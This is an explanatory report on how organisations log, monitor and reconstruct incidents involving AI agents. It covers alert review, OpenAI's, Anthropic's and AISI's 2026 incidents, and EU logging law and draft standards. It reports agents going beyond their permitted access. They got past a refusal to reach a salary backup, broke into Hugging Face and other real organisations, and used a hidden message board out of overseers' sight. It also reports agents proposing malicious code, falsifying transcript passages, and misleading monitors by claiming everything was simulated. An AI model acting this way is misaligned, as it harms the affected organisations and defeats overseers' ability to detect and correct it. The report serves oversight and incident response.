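| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 72.8% | 5.9% | 7.3 | 589 | 1.2% |

The last row uses the revised rules' rates from the table above. Routine office work would probably cause fewer false alarms than tasks designed to tempt an agent, but even with a quarter as many, the company would still get about 150 alerts.

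A second AI reviewer can reduce the number of false alerts that reach a person. If it confirmed 95% of the real alerts and only 10% of the false ones, about 9 real and 10 false alerts would get through. This works only if the two reviewers tend to make different mistakes, and two AI models that read the same transcript may well be misled by the same excuse.

The company also needs to know how accurate its reviewers are. Comparing their verdicts is a poor way to find out. *AgentLTL* (2026) checked 1,917 runs for whether the records supported the agent's answer, once with fixed rules and once with an AI judge. The two methods agreed on 77.6% of the runs, which sounds good. But the rules accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and two methods that accepted answers at random at these rates would agree about 75.4% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same answers. Cohen's kappa, a common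 measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove that the reviewers were right. As *Transect* (2026) points out, proving that requires comparing their answers with known correct ones, usually the checked judgements of a human expert. The company could test its AI reviewer on runs that people have already judged, and have people read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag.

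### What a person needs to see

A person who opens the alert about agent A's run should not have to search through 40 calls and their results. *Transect* describes software that divides a long run into phases and links each part of the summary to the original records. *Insights Generator* (2026) asks AI systems that analyse many runs at once to support each finding with quotes and run identifiers, report how many runs the finding affects, and mark it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

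For agent A's run, the screen should show:

- Tomas's instruction to tidy the folder
- calls 21 to 27 in order, with their outcomes
- the rule that matched
- the AI reviewer's verdict, with links to the records it cites
- anything the run changed or left behind
- earlier alerts about the same agent, account or folder, including closed ones

The calls should come before the AI's verdict, so that the person can form an opinion first. The salary figures should stay hidden.

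Neither Tomas nor the team that configured agent A should be able to close the alert, just as that team can't delete the logs. A member of the security staff could close it as a false alarm. If the agent did reach the salary file, the person responsible for Salaries should have to agree before anyone closes the alert. An alert that nobody has had time to review should stay open and pass to someone else after a day.

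The decision goes into the audit trail as well:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | Number 212, calls 21 to 27 of run 7f3c |
| Raised by | Rule 9 (archive opened after a refusal) |
| AI reviewer's verdict | Suspicious, citing calls 22 and 27 |
| Decision | Real |
| Reason | The archive contains a copy of rates_2026.xlsx |
| Decided by | Security staff, with the agreement of the person responsible for Salaries |
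| Follow-up | Remove the backup, extend the gateway rule to cover copying |

The reason for dismissing an alert matters because reviewers can start to answer "false alarm" by default. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses automated monitors to find flaws in the tasks it trains them on. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitors' alerts as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert. A second person could also recheck a random sample of closed alerts each month.

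A week without alerts may mean that the alerts aren't arriving. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an internal setting to stop a safety filter from blocking also stopped it from recording what it flagged, so nothing reached the reviewers. That case involved people chatting with a model, not agents at work, but the same mistake could stop alerts from an agent monitor. The company can guard against this by planting a harmless test record every day and checking that the alert arrives.

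### OpenAI's early signals

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the company realised what its agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI describes four of them in its technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board |
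| 27 June | Responders traced a network alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over the package repository | OpenAI rebuilt the repository and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the break-in that Hugging Face had announced | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |

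Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed several of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

Each sign could have had a fairly innocent explanation, such as an agent behaving oddly, a noisy security test or a crashed service. Together, the first three showed that agents kept using the same repository to communicate and to get around their restrictions. If staff had logged all three under the repository's name, the responders on 27 June could have found the observation from May, and those on 5 July could have found both earlier entries. This requires people to log their chance observations in the same place as automated alerts, and to search back far enough, since about a month passed between the first two signs.

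The alert of 27 June also shows why an alert should stay open until someone has explained the behavior that triggered it. Responders knew that agents were passing messages through a service meant for installing software. If the tests could have continued only once responders had found out why the agents were doing this and what they were sharing, someone would have had to study the board before 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again early on 8 July.

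### Thirty minutes to notify, thirty to decide

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It wants to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to a page. A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can decide to pause, isolate or restart a system.

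The rule about pausing is probably the most valuable change. It would have stopped the 27 June evaluation unless staff could show that the alert was false. The rule will also stop some harmless work, so OpenAI needs a low rate of false alarms among its severe alerts, but it doesn't report that rate.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this assessment already knowing what to look for. There would have been time to act, because just over three days passed between the first internet access on 8 July and the first leak of data from Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. But an early warning only helps if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the leak without preventing it.

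Some harm happens before a person can respond to an alert. Agent A opened the backup 70 seconds after its first request for Salaries, so only a check before the action could have stopped it. Anthropic now uses such a check in its cybersecurity evaluations. When a classifier detects that an agent is trying to break out of its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

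### Anthropic's search of old runs

Anthropic introduced that classifier after finding break-ins that nobody had noticed at the time. When OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, Anthropic decided to look for anything similar in its own past evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

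| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching and, after the first suspicious transcripts, stops all its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner, Irregular, and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes its findings |

A configuration mistake gave agents internet access in tests that should have been offline, and the agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, they gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the activity themselves.

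The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so the evidence had been in the transcripts for about three months before a two-day search found it. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it usually only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Only 6 of the 141,006 runs searched were involved, so a random sample of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. An automatic alert whenever a supposedly offline run connected to a public address would have been much more likely to catch them.

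The AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the search. Anyone who reports a clean result should therefore also state which records the search covered.

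Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty set-up, because the agents had written that they believed the systems were simulated. In September it said it had made overly strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. After closer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task and had acted recklessly. Publishing quickly was still right, because the affected organisations needed to know about the break-ins before anyone could explain them.

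Anthropic then tested whether a monitor that it runs on its own agents' transcripts would have caught the incidents. For an agent running on its Mythos 5 model, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because it accepted the agent's written claim that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the agent's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the agent hadn't described it in its reasoning. A company could therefore give one AI reviewer the full transcript and another a copy without the reasoning, and have a person check any run that either one flags. This would catch more bad runs but also produce more false alarms.

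Old records are also useful during normal operation. After the alert about agent A, the security staff could apply the new rule about archives and refusals to the past year's 182,500 runs. If the rule matched 1.9% of them, an AI reviewer would read about 3,500 runs, and the company would learn whether agent A was the first to open the March backup after a refusal.

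## Reconstructing an incident from the records

After reviewing alert 212, the security staff know that agent A opened a copy of the salary file, but not whether anyone else has seen the figures. Suppose nobody searched for leftovers on Friday, so the unpacked copy stayed on agent A's machine all weekend while other agents ran there. To find out who read it, the staff have to combine records from several systems, some of which have gaps.

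### From an alert to a sequence of events

The work has seven steps:

1. Stop the agents involved, or isolate them from everything they can write to.
2. Preserve every record and leftover that could bear on the incident.
3. Align the clocks of the systems that kept the records.
4. Join the records by run identifier and credential.
5. Put the events in order, with the source of each.
6. Estimate how much of the activity the records cover.
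7. State what is missing.

Agent A's run is over, but new runs could start on its machine at any time. The staff disconnect the machine from the network but leave it switched on to preserve its memory. Isolating one machine isn't enough where many agents share a service. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation from running and initially cut off all outbound network access from its research containers.

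The staff then copy the transcripts of every run on the machine since Friday, the gateway and file store logs, and the machine's telemetry. They work on the copies and keep a hash of each original. They also save each run's model version and configuration in case they need to repeat it.

To align two clocks, the staff look for an event that both systems recorded. The file store saved version 32 of the budget at 16:42:08, and the telemetry has the matching connection at 16:43:38, so the machine's clock was 90 seconds fast. Without this correction, the backup would seem to have been open 90 seconds later than it was. Clocks also drift, so they repeat the comparison with an event from Sunday.

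The telemetry shows that a program opened the unpacked salary file on Saturday morning in a container labelled "run b210". According to the harness's log, someone in the sales department had started this run to summarise price lists. The sales agent's chain of thought shows that it mistook rates_2026.xlsx for a price list. The staff search the file store's log for the token that run b210 used and find a new document, price_summary.docx, which contains three salaries. They need both the run label and the token because the telemetry doesn't include the token and the file store's log doesn't include the run.

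| Time, by the file store's clock | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:44 | Agent A unpacks the backup | Harness and telemetry |
| Saturday, 11:05 | Run b210 opens the salary file | Telemetry only |
| Saturday, 11:09 | Run b210 saves price_summary.docx | Harness and file store |
| Sunday, 02:00 to 03:10 | Unknown | No telemetry, because the monitoring program was restarting |
| Monday, 08:30 to 09:50 | Four accounts in sales open the summary | File store only |

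To estimate how much the transcripts cover, the staff need events from a record that doesn't depend on them. They pick 50 random file versions that agents saved over the weekend and find the tool calls that produced 47 of them, so the transcripts cover roughly 94% of saved changes. They learn little about coverage of file reads, because reading a file doesn't create a new version.

Their report should state that one other run opened the file, that four accounts opened the summary, and that nobody knows what happened on the machine during 70 minutes on Sunday. Without the last point, the person responsible for Salaries might assume that only four people need a phone call.

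### 20 million entries and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the fullest public test of such a procedure on AI agents. OpenAI had already stopped the agents and preserved the data, so the investigators began by working out what data they had.

OpenAI's copy of the main message board, part of its package repository's cache, held about 20 million files and directories. Agents had started their messages with the same two letters, which narrowed the search to 1.2 million entries. About 87% of these were fragments of files, because agents split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries to post it. After reassembling the fragments, Wijk and colleagues had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They believe the entries they could not classify contain a few hundred more files and a few thousand more messages, which would bring the total to over 70,000.

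This reduction set aside 18.8 million entries that did not look like messages. The investigators examined them only with the help of an OpenAI researcher. In a sample chosen by an AI model, more than 90% were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and fewer than 5% looked like ordinary use of the cache. Most seem to be traces of agents trying to reach outside addresses or move data. Someone studying what agents wrote to each other could safely leave these entries out, but an investigator who wanted to know everything the agents had tried would need them.

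The choice of transcripts mattered even more. OpenAI first supplied about 80 and then another 200, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search favours agents that are already under suspicion. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript of the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location and the two letters. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Readers can tell that such a rule leaves out agents that never came across the board.

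Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a joint project. The fuller set of records showed that it was usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

### Estimating the time of each action

The investigators filled in the missing times of individual actions with a simple formula. If an agent saw the time at steps a and b, step k in between gets this estimate:

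t(k) = t(a) + (k − a) / (b − a) · (t(b) − t(a))

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:20 at step 140. Step 110 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:05. The formula assumes that every step takes equally long. If step 105 was a slow search that took 15 minutes, step 110 happened at about 14:16.

The investigators tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 90% within about a minute, and 99.8% within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. They note that known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy.

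That makes the 20 exact times from OpenAI a useful second check. The investigators' times were right to within seconds for the ten steps at which an agent had seen a clock, and their estimates were right to within a few minutes for the ten steps in between. Twenty is too few to reveal rare large errors, and Wijk and colleagues expect that some estimates near the start or end of a transcript are off by hours.

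The recorded times are accurate enough to show that agents first read files from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July and first ran commands there at around 16:00. They can't show which of two agents had an idea first if both had it within the same few minutes. One event seemed to predate the message board it depended on. The investigators suspect that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the software misclassified the event.

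### Tracing 100 messages

The 100 messages that the investigators traced back to their authors also show how much the transcripts left out. The sample came from 7 to 13 July and excluded files. The full results explain most of the seven messages without an exact match:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
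| Found the agent, but a container reset had erased that part | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent it, but not when | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

(These figures add up to 101, so the published table presumably counts one message twice.)

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts cover less of it, a bit over 90%, because a transcript can belong to the right agent and still lack the relevant part. With a sample of 100, the share of messages that can be traced to an exact action could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how long container resets lasted, suggests that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with these figures.

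The same kind of test had shown that the earlier dataset was incomplete. OpenAI took 2,000 random messages, picked out about 300 that clearly concerned the attack, and could trace only 25% of those to the 285 or so transcripts the investigators had at the time. OpenAI estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for authors the search had missed. If the investigators had published after their first visit without such a test, readers would not have known that most of the activity was missing.

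Even the final figure applies only to the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would not appear in the sample or, because of how OpenAI selected the transcripts, in the dataset. Deleted messages would also be missing from the sample, although the investigators saw no successful deletion.

### What the datasets left out

Container resets caused some of the gaps. A reset returned an agent's machine to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of its transcript and memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages there that it did not remember sending. Some transcripts also end too early. In the sample, agents posted messages between half an hour and three and a half hours after the last entry in their transcripts.

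The agents also communicated outside the main board, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the repository. They had started a different board in the repository about five hours before the main one, and they exchanged some files through outside services. The investigators had an AI model search the transcripts for other channels, but it missed one that was found in a search for deleted messages.

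The records cover little of the weeks before the attack. OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. They had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing from that period.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment for reasons that remain unexplained. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, since the agents hadn't written about running out of budget together. A log entry recording who or what ended each run would probably have shown the cause.

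### Mistakes by AI analysts

A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. Even if each transcript had been only that long, reading 1,300 of them would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days, and AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

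These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When Wijk and colleagues asked for a second opinion on the malicious change with the harmless description, the second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

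The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour. Searches like these are better at showing that something happened than that it didn't, because a person can check the passages the software found but not the ones it missed. The search for falsified passages found 96 transcripts but missed at least one case the investigators knew about, so their figure is a minimum. The same caution applies to their finding that no agent tried to alert a human. The search found between three and six agents that considered it, and there may have been others.

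Counting the messages was also difficult. The analysts built a separate database from the transcripts, and it contained about 110,000 messages, far more than the board itself. Some were duplicates, but the investigators think more were messages that agents had tried and failed to post. An outcome field for each attempt would have distinguished the failed posts from the successful ones.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they also say that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available. Their safest findings rest on quoted passages or on agreement between the transcripts and the board. Their accounts of what individual agents were thinking over many hours deserve more caution, because the investigators could not always read enough of a transcript to check them.

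### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the same events without any of OpenAI's transcripts. While shutting the agents out, its responders recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox, an isolated computer that the agents had taken over and used as a base. According to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes, the responders matched these logs with records from Hugging Face's own platform and sorted about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 clusters.

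The agents controlled the sandbox, so its logs alone would have been weak evidence. The outside review in August provided a further check. The table sets the daily counts, which come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, beside the findings of Wijk and colleagues:

| July | Actions that Hugging Face recovered | Findings from OpenAI's records |
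|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Agents take over the outside sandbox |
| 10 | 1,135 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 | 7,677 | Hundreds of agents join the attack, and traffic on the board peaks |
| 12 | 3,892 | Many agents stop at around 01:30 |
| 13 | 1,130 | The remaining agents lose access |

Both records put the peak on 11 July, and the date is more credible because investigators compiled them separately. The records differ on who attacked and why. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", while OpenAI's transcripts show about 700 agents. Hugging Face inferred that the aim was to steal the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. A victim's logs may contain every command without showing how many agents sent them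 or why.

Hugging Face has better evidence about the damage. According to noze, it could use its network records to rule out bulk copying of the one internal database the agents had read. It also compared its published software with the expected hashes and found no changes. OpenAI could not have established either finding from its transcripts.

The log was hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told the magazine that the agents had made every destructive request to Hugging Face's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the action. An analyst who counted those requests without looking at their arguments would have badly overestimated the harm. SANS, a security training organisation, says the log was also full of agents' monologues and of code from the test that resembled real attack tools. The agents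 had encoded much of their data, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. The responders recovered the rest only after decoding the data.

The responders also lost time because of their tools. Hugging Face says they first gave the log to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without the filters. An organisation that expects to use AI in an investigation should therefore choose a model in advance and test it on realistic attack records.

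Accounts differ on why Hugging Face did not react sooner. noze blames a failure to connect signals from different security tools, but Hugging Face says it discovered the break-in by connecting them. Anzenna, a security company, has an explanation that fits better, which is that the software connected the signals but did not raise the alert's severity, so nobody on call received it. Hugging Face says a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes, on any day of the week.

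### How the two investigations met

According to OpenAI, nothing about its 19 July alert suggested a connection with the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff found the connection through the account at another company where the agents had kept stolen material. They traced the account from a file the agents had stored there, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials they had found in it.

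Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out the reply as his favourite detail, because OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it learned that the credentials had already been revoked. Three items turned out to be in both companies' records:

| Item | What the match suggests | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two stolen credentials | OpenAI's agents held what the intruder had taken | Someone else could have stolen them and stored them in the same account |
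| The account at the other company | Both investigations had found the same storage place | Its password had been public, so strangers could have used it too |
| The name of OpenAI's package repository server | The intruder had some link to OpenAI's internal network | Someone could have copied the name from a leaked file |

Each explanation is possible, but it is hard to believe all three at once. OpenAI first took the credentials as a sign that the two incidents might be the same, then took the server name and the account as further support.

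Neither company had to hand over its logs to make this comparison. Two organisations can exchange short lists of account names, server names, network addresses and times, with hashes in place of credentials. A plain hash is safe here because a token, unlike a salary, is too hard to guess.

An exchange like this might have worked three days earlier, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer. Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July had included no account or server names for readers to look up, and it is unclear whether its staff had found OpenAI's server name by then. A victim may have good reasons not to publish such details during an investigation, but it could still offer them privately to any organisation that runs agents on a large scale and is willing to search its own records.

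### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI reconstructed its incident much more easily, although its first warning also came from general network monitoring. On the morning of 28 July, a security tool reported unusual data transfers from one of its test systems. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change the agent had proposed to a public software project. AISI contained the incident within an hour and also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

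Over the following hours and days, AISI staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading. Of the runs, 43 used Mythos 5, 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 used five other models. Because staff already knew which runs to examine, AISI could report what share contained unsanctioned actions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and its investigators spent much of their effort finding out which ones were relevant.

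A small number of runs also makes it easier to see which events belong together. AISI stresses that the 19 unsanctioned actions were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from the same run. Given a list of 19 alerts without run identifiers, a reader could have mistaken them for the work of 19 different agents.

Although the incident was contained quickly after the alert, the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI concedes that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked it sooner. When AISI published its report, it was still settling the scope of an independent review with METR. It had not been able to establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The evidence its analysts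 had examined by then was mixed.

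## What laws and standards require

The security staff could trace three salaries to a sales document because the company had kept transcripts, service logs and telemetry. If the company is in the European Union, whose AI law includes logging requirements, it probably had no specific duty to keep most of these records.

### The logging articles of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* says that high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that the logs have to serve:

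- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which it has changed substantially
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The article goes into more detail than this only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German technology association VDE, those logs must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for an agent that edits files, even if it is high-risk, so the agent's provider has to work out which tool calls are relevant events.

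Providers must also keep automatically generated logs "when under their control", according to Article 16 as reproduced in EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the consolidated text. Article 19, to which Article 16 refers, sets a minimum of six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, again only for logs under their control. Both periods can be longer if the system's purpose calls for it, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them.

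The retention duty covers logs "automatically generated by" the system. In a shared folder, that presumably includes the harness's transcript, since the harness is part of the system. It probably doesn't include the file store's service log, because the file store is a separate product that keeps its log whether or not an agent is involved. A company could therefore meet the duty by keeping only the transcript and let the service log expire, which would leave Ines without the best check on the transcript.

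Six months is also fairly short. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August, so a log kept for exactly six months would have been deleted by then.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or property, or a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and must investigate it. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Deployers usually report through the provider, but according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 26, Article 73 applies to a deployer who can't reach the provider.

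This rule against altering evidence would be useful after an agent incident, but it covers only "the AI system concerned". OpenAI cleared the first message board when it rebuilt its package repository, and a repository for installing software is arguably not part of the AI system. Article 73 also requires the provider to report to the authorities, but not to tell the organisation whose systems the agent entered. An agency in Services Australia's position might still have to wait for somebody to pass the news on.

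None of these duties applies yet. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products covered by Annex I a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act, so the logging article now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

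### Why most workplace agents fall outside

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, grading exams and running critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of such a product can be high-risk. Neither annex lists tidying a project folder. Classification depends on what a system is for, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it has broad access or many people share the folder.

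The same agent can become high-risk when it is given a new task. If the personnel department asked agent A to rank job applicants, the company would be using it for recruitment. If the agent's provider never intended that use, the company may take on the provider's duties, including making sure the system can log events. If agent A only renamed the applicants' files, an exemption for narrow procedural tasks might apply. An organisation that lets staff give an agent any instruction may not notice when a task makes the agent high-risk, so it should decide in advance which tasks are off limits.

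The logging articles would probably not have required better records of the tests involved in the July 2026 incidents either, because they cover systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service. According to an August 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during evaluations and, on the public accounts, none happened in ordinary commercial use.

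### Data protection limits the log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agent A's transcript, because it names Tomas and contains his colleagues' salaries. Under the GDPR, a company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed retention period.

For a high-risk system, the six-month minimum will give the company a legal reason to keep the logs, but for agent A the company has to justify for itself how long it keeps them. The chance that salary figures might be useful someday is a weak reason to keep them for five years. Security incidents often surface months later, so the need to investigate them is a good reason to keep the call entries for a year or two. This difference is also a reason to delete file contents sooner than the call entries, as suggested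 earlier.

People can also ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them. If agent A read an employee's salary, she could request the parts of the transcript that concern her, and the company would have to remove the other salaries first. Removing them is easier if the harness has labelled what each result contains.

Besides setting limits, the GDPR requires companies to document personal data breaches, including their effects and what the company did about them. The spread of the salary figures to the sales department may well be such a breach. So the clearest legal reason for the company to reconstruct agent A's run today is that the agent read personal data, while the missing invoice gives the company no comparable legal reason.

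### ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1

Two draft standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 of the AI Act leaves out. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes the technical side of logging, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and connects it with the Act. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method has to show that the method meets those requirements.

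CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, circulated the international draft in Europe. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings:

| Origin of the trigger | Examples in the draft |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, a user's request, the outcome of that request |
| Automated monitoring | Attacks, unwanted bias, inputs the system wasn't designed for, gradual changes in the model's performance |
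| Human oversight | A person intervening in or overriding the system |

Separate triggers for a request and its outcome resemble the paired entries recommended earlier for tool calls, but the request here is the user's, such as Tomas's "Please tidy the project folder", not one of the 40 tool calls agent A then made. The draft mentions communication between a system and its components as something a log can include, but does not require it. VDE lists failed operations, retries and recovery steps among the information to record about errors, which would help with the call that lost its connection. It is less clear whether a refusal by the gateway counts as an error, since the system is then working as intended.

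The events a provider has to log depend on risk, although, according to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important until the system is running. In the technical documentation, the provider must at least explain its choice of events and state how precise the timestamps are and what the system does when the log runs out of memory. An auditor could use this documentation to ask why a provider had left out refused calls.

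In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The 2025 draft says that entries about events "should be timestamped", so a log without times for individual actions, like the July transcripts, might still comply. The draft also recommends a common date format and a way to determine the time zone. Following these recommendations would have avoided the two dates for the Medicare breach.

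CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the enquiry draft of prEN 18229-1. It defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't occur. If agent B failed to update the budget one night, that would be an event, even though nothing in the folder had changed. The draft also has a section on regularly reassessing which events to log.

The duty to log is narrower than the definition because it depends on hazards, which are potential sources of harm. Harm here means damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. Suppose agent A were high-risk. The provider would have good reason to log call 27, because reading the salaries would affect the privacy of the agent's colleagues, and privacy is a fundamental right. Deleting row 14 left a supplier unpaid for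 a while, but the provider could reasonably decide that this was outside the standard, so the standard would be little help to Ines.

The draft's retention rule is stricter than the Act's for some systems. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must make sure logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This is a better rule than a fixed number of months, since a leak of medical records may take years to surface. But it is hard to apply in advance, because a provider that has never seen such a leak can only guess how long it would take to discover.

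Both texts are still drafts. On 5 June 2026, Smith reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 was at public enquiry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, also lists a 2026 final draft of ISO/IEC 24970. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the Serbian standards body, gives 27 July as the date of the next stage for prEN 18229-1, which by the usual numbering is the close of the enquiry. Public listings show no later step for either text. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the first of the Act's new deadlines. Any delay would leave providers little time to adapt.

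Lagonsin (2026), in *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*, reports that the British standards body has published EN 18286, a standard on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. The draft logging standard builds on EN 18286, which covers how a provider organises its work but does not specify the log itself.

### Guidance from governments

Voluntary official guidance covers ordinary agents that the AI Act leaves out. The joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies warns about incomplete event records. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and one of NIST's centres is studying how identification, authentication and authorisation should work for agents. This work could eventually solve the problem of shared credentials, but it concerns who acted more than what the record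 of the action should contain.

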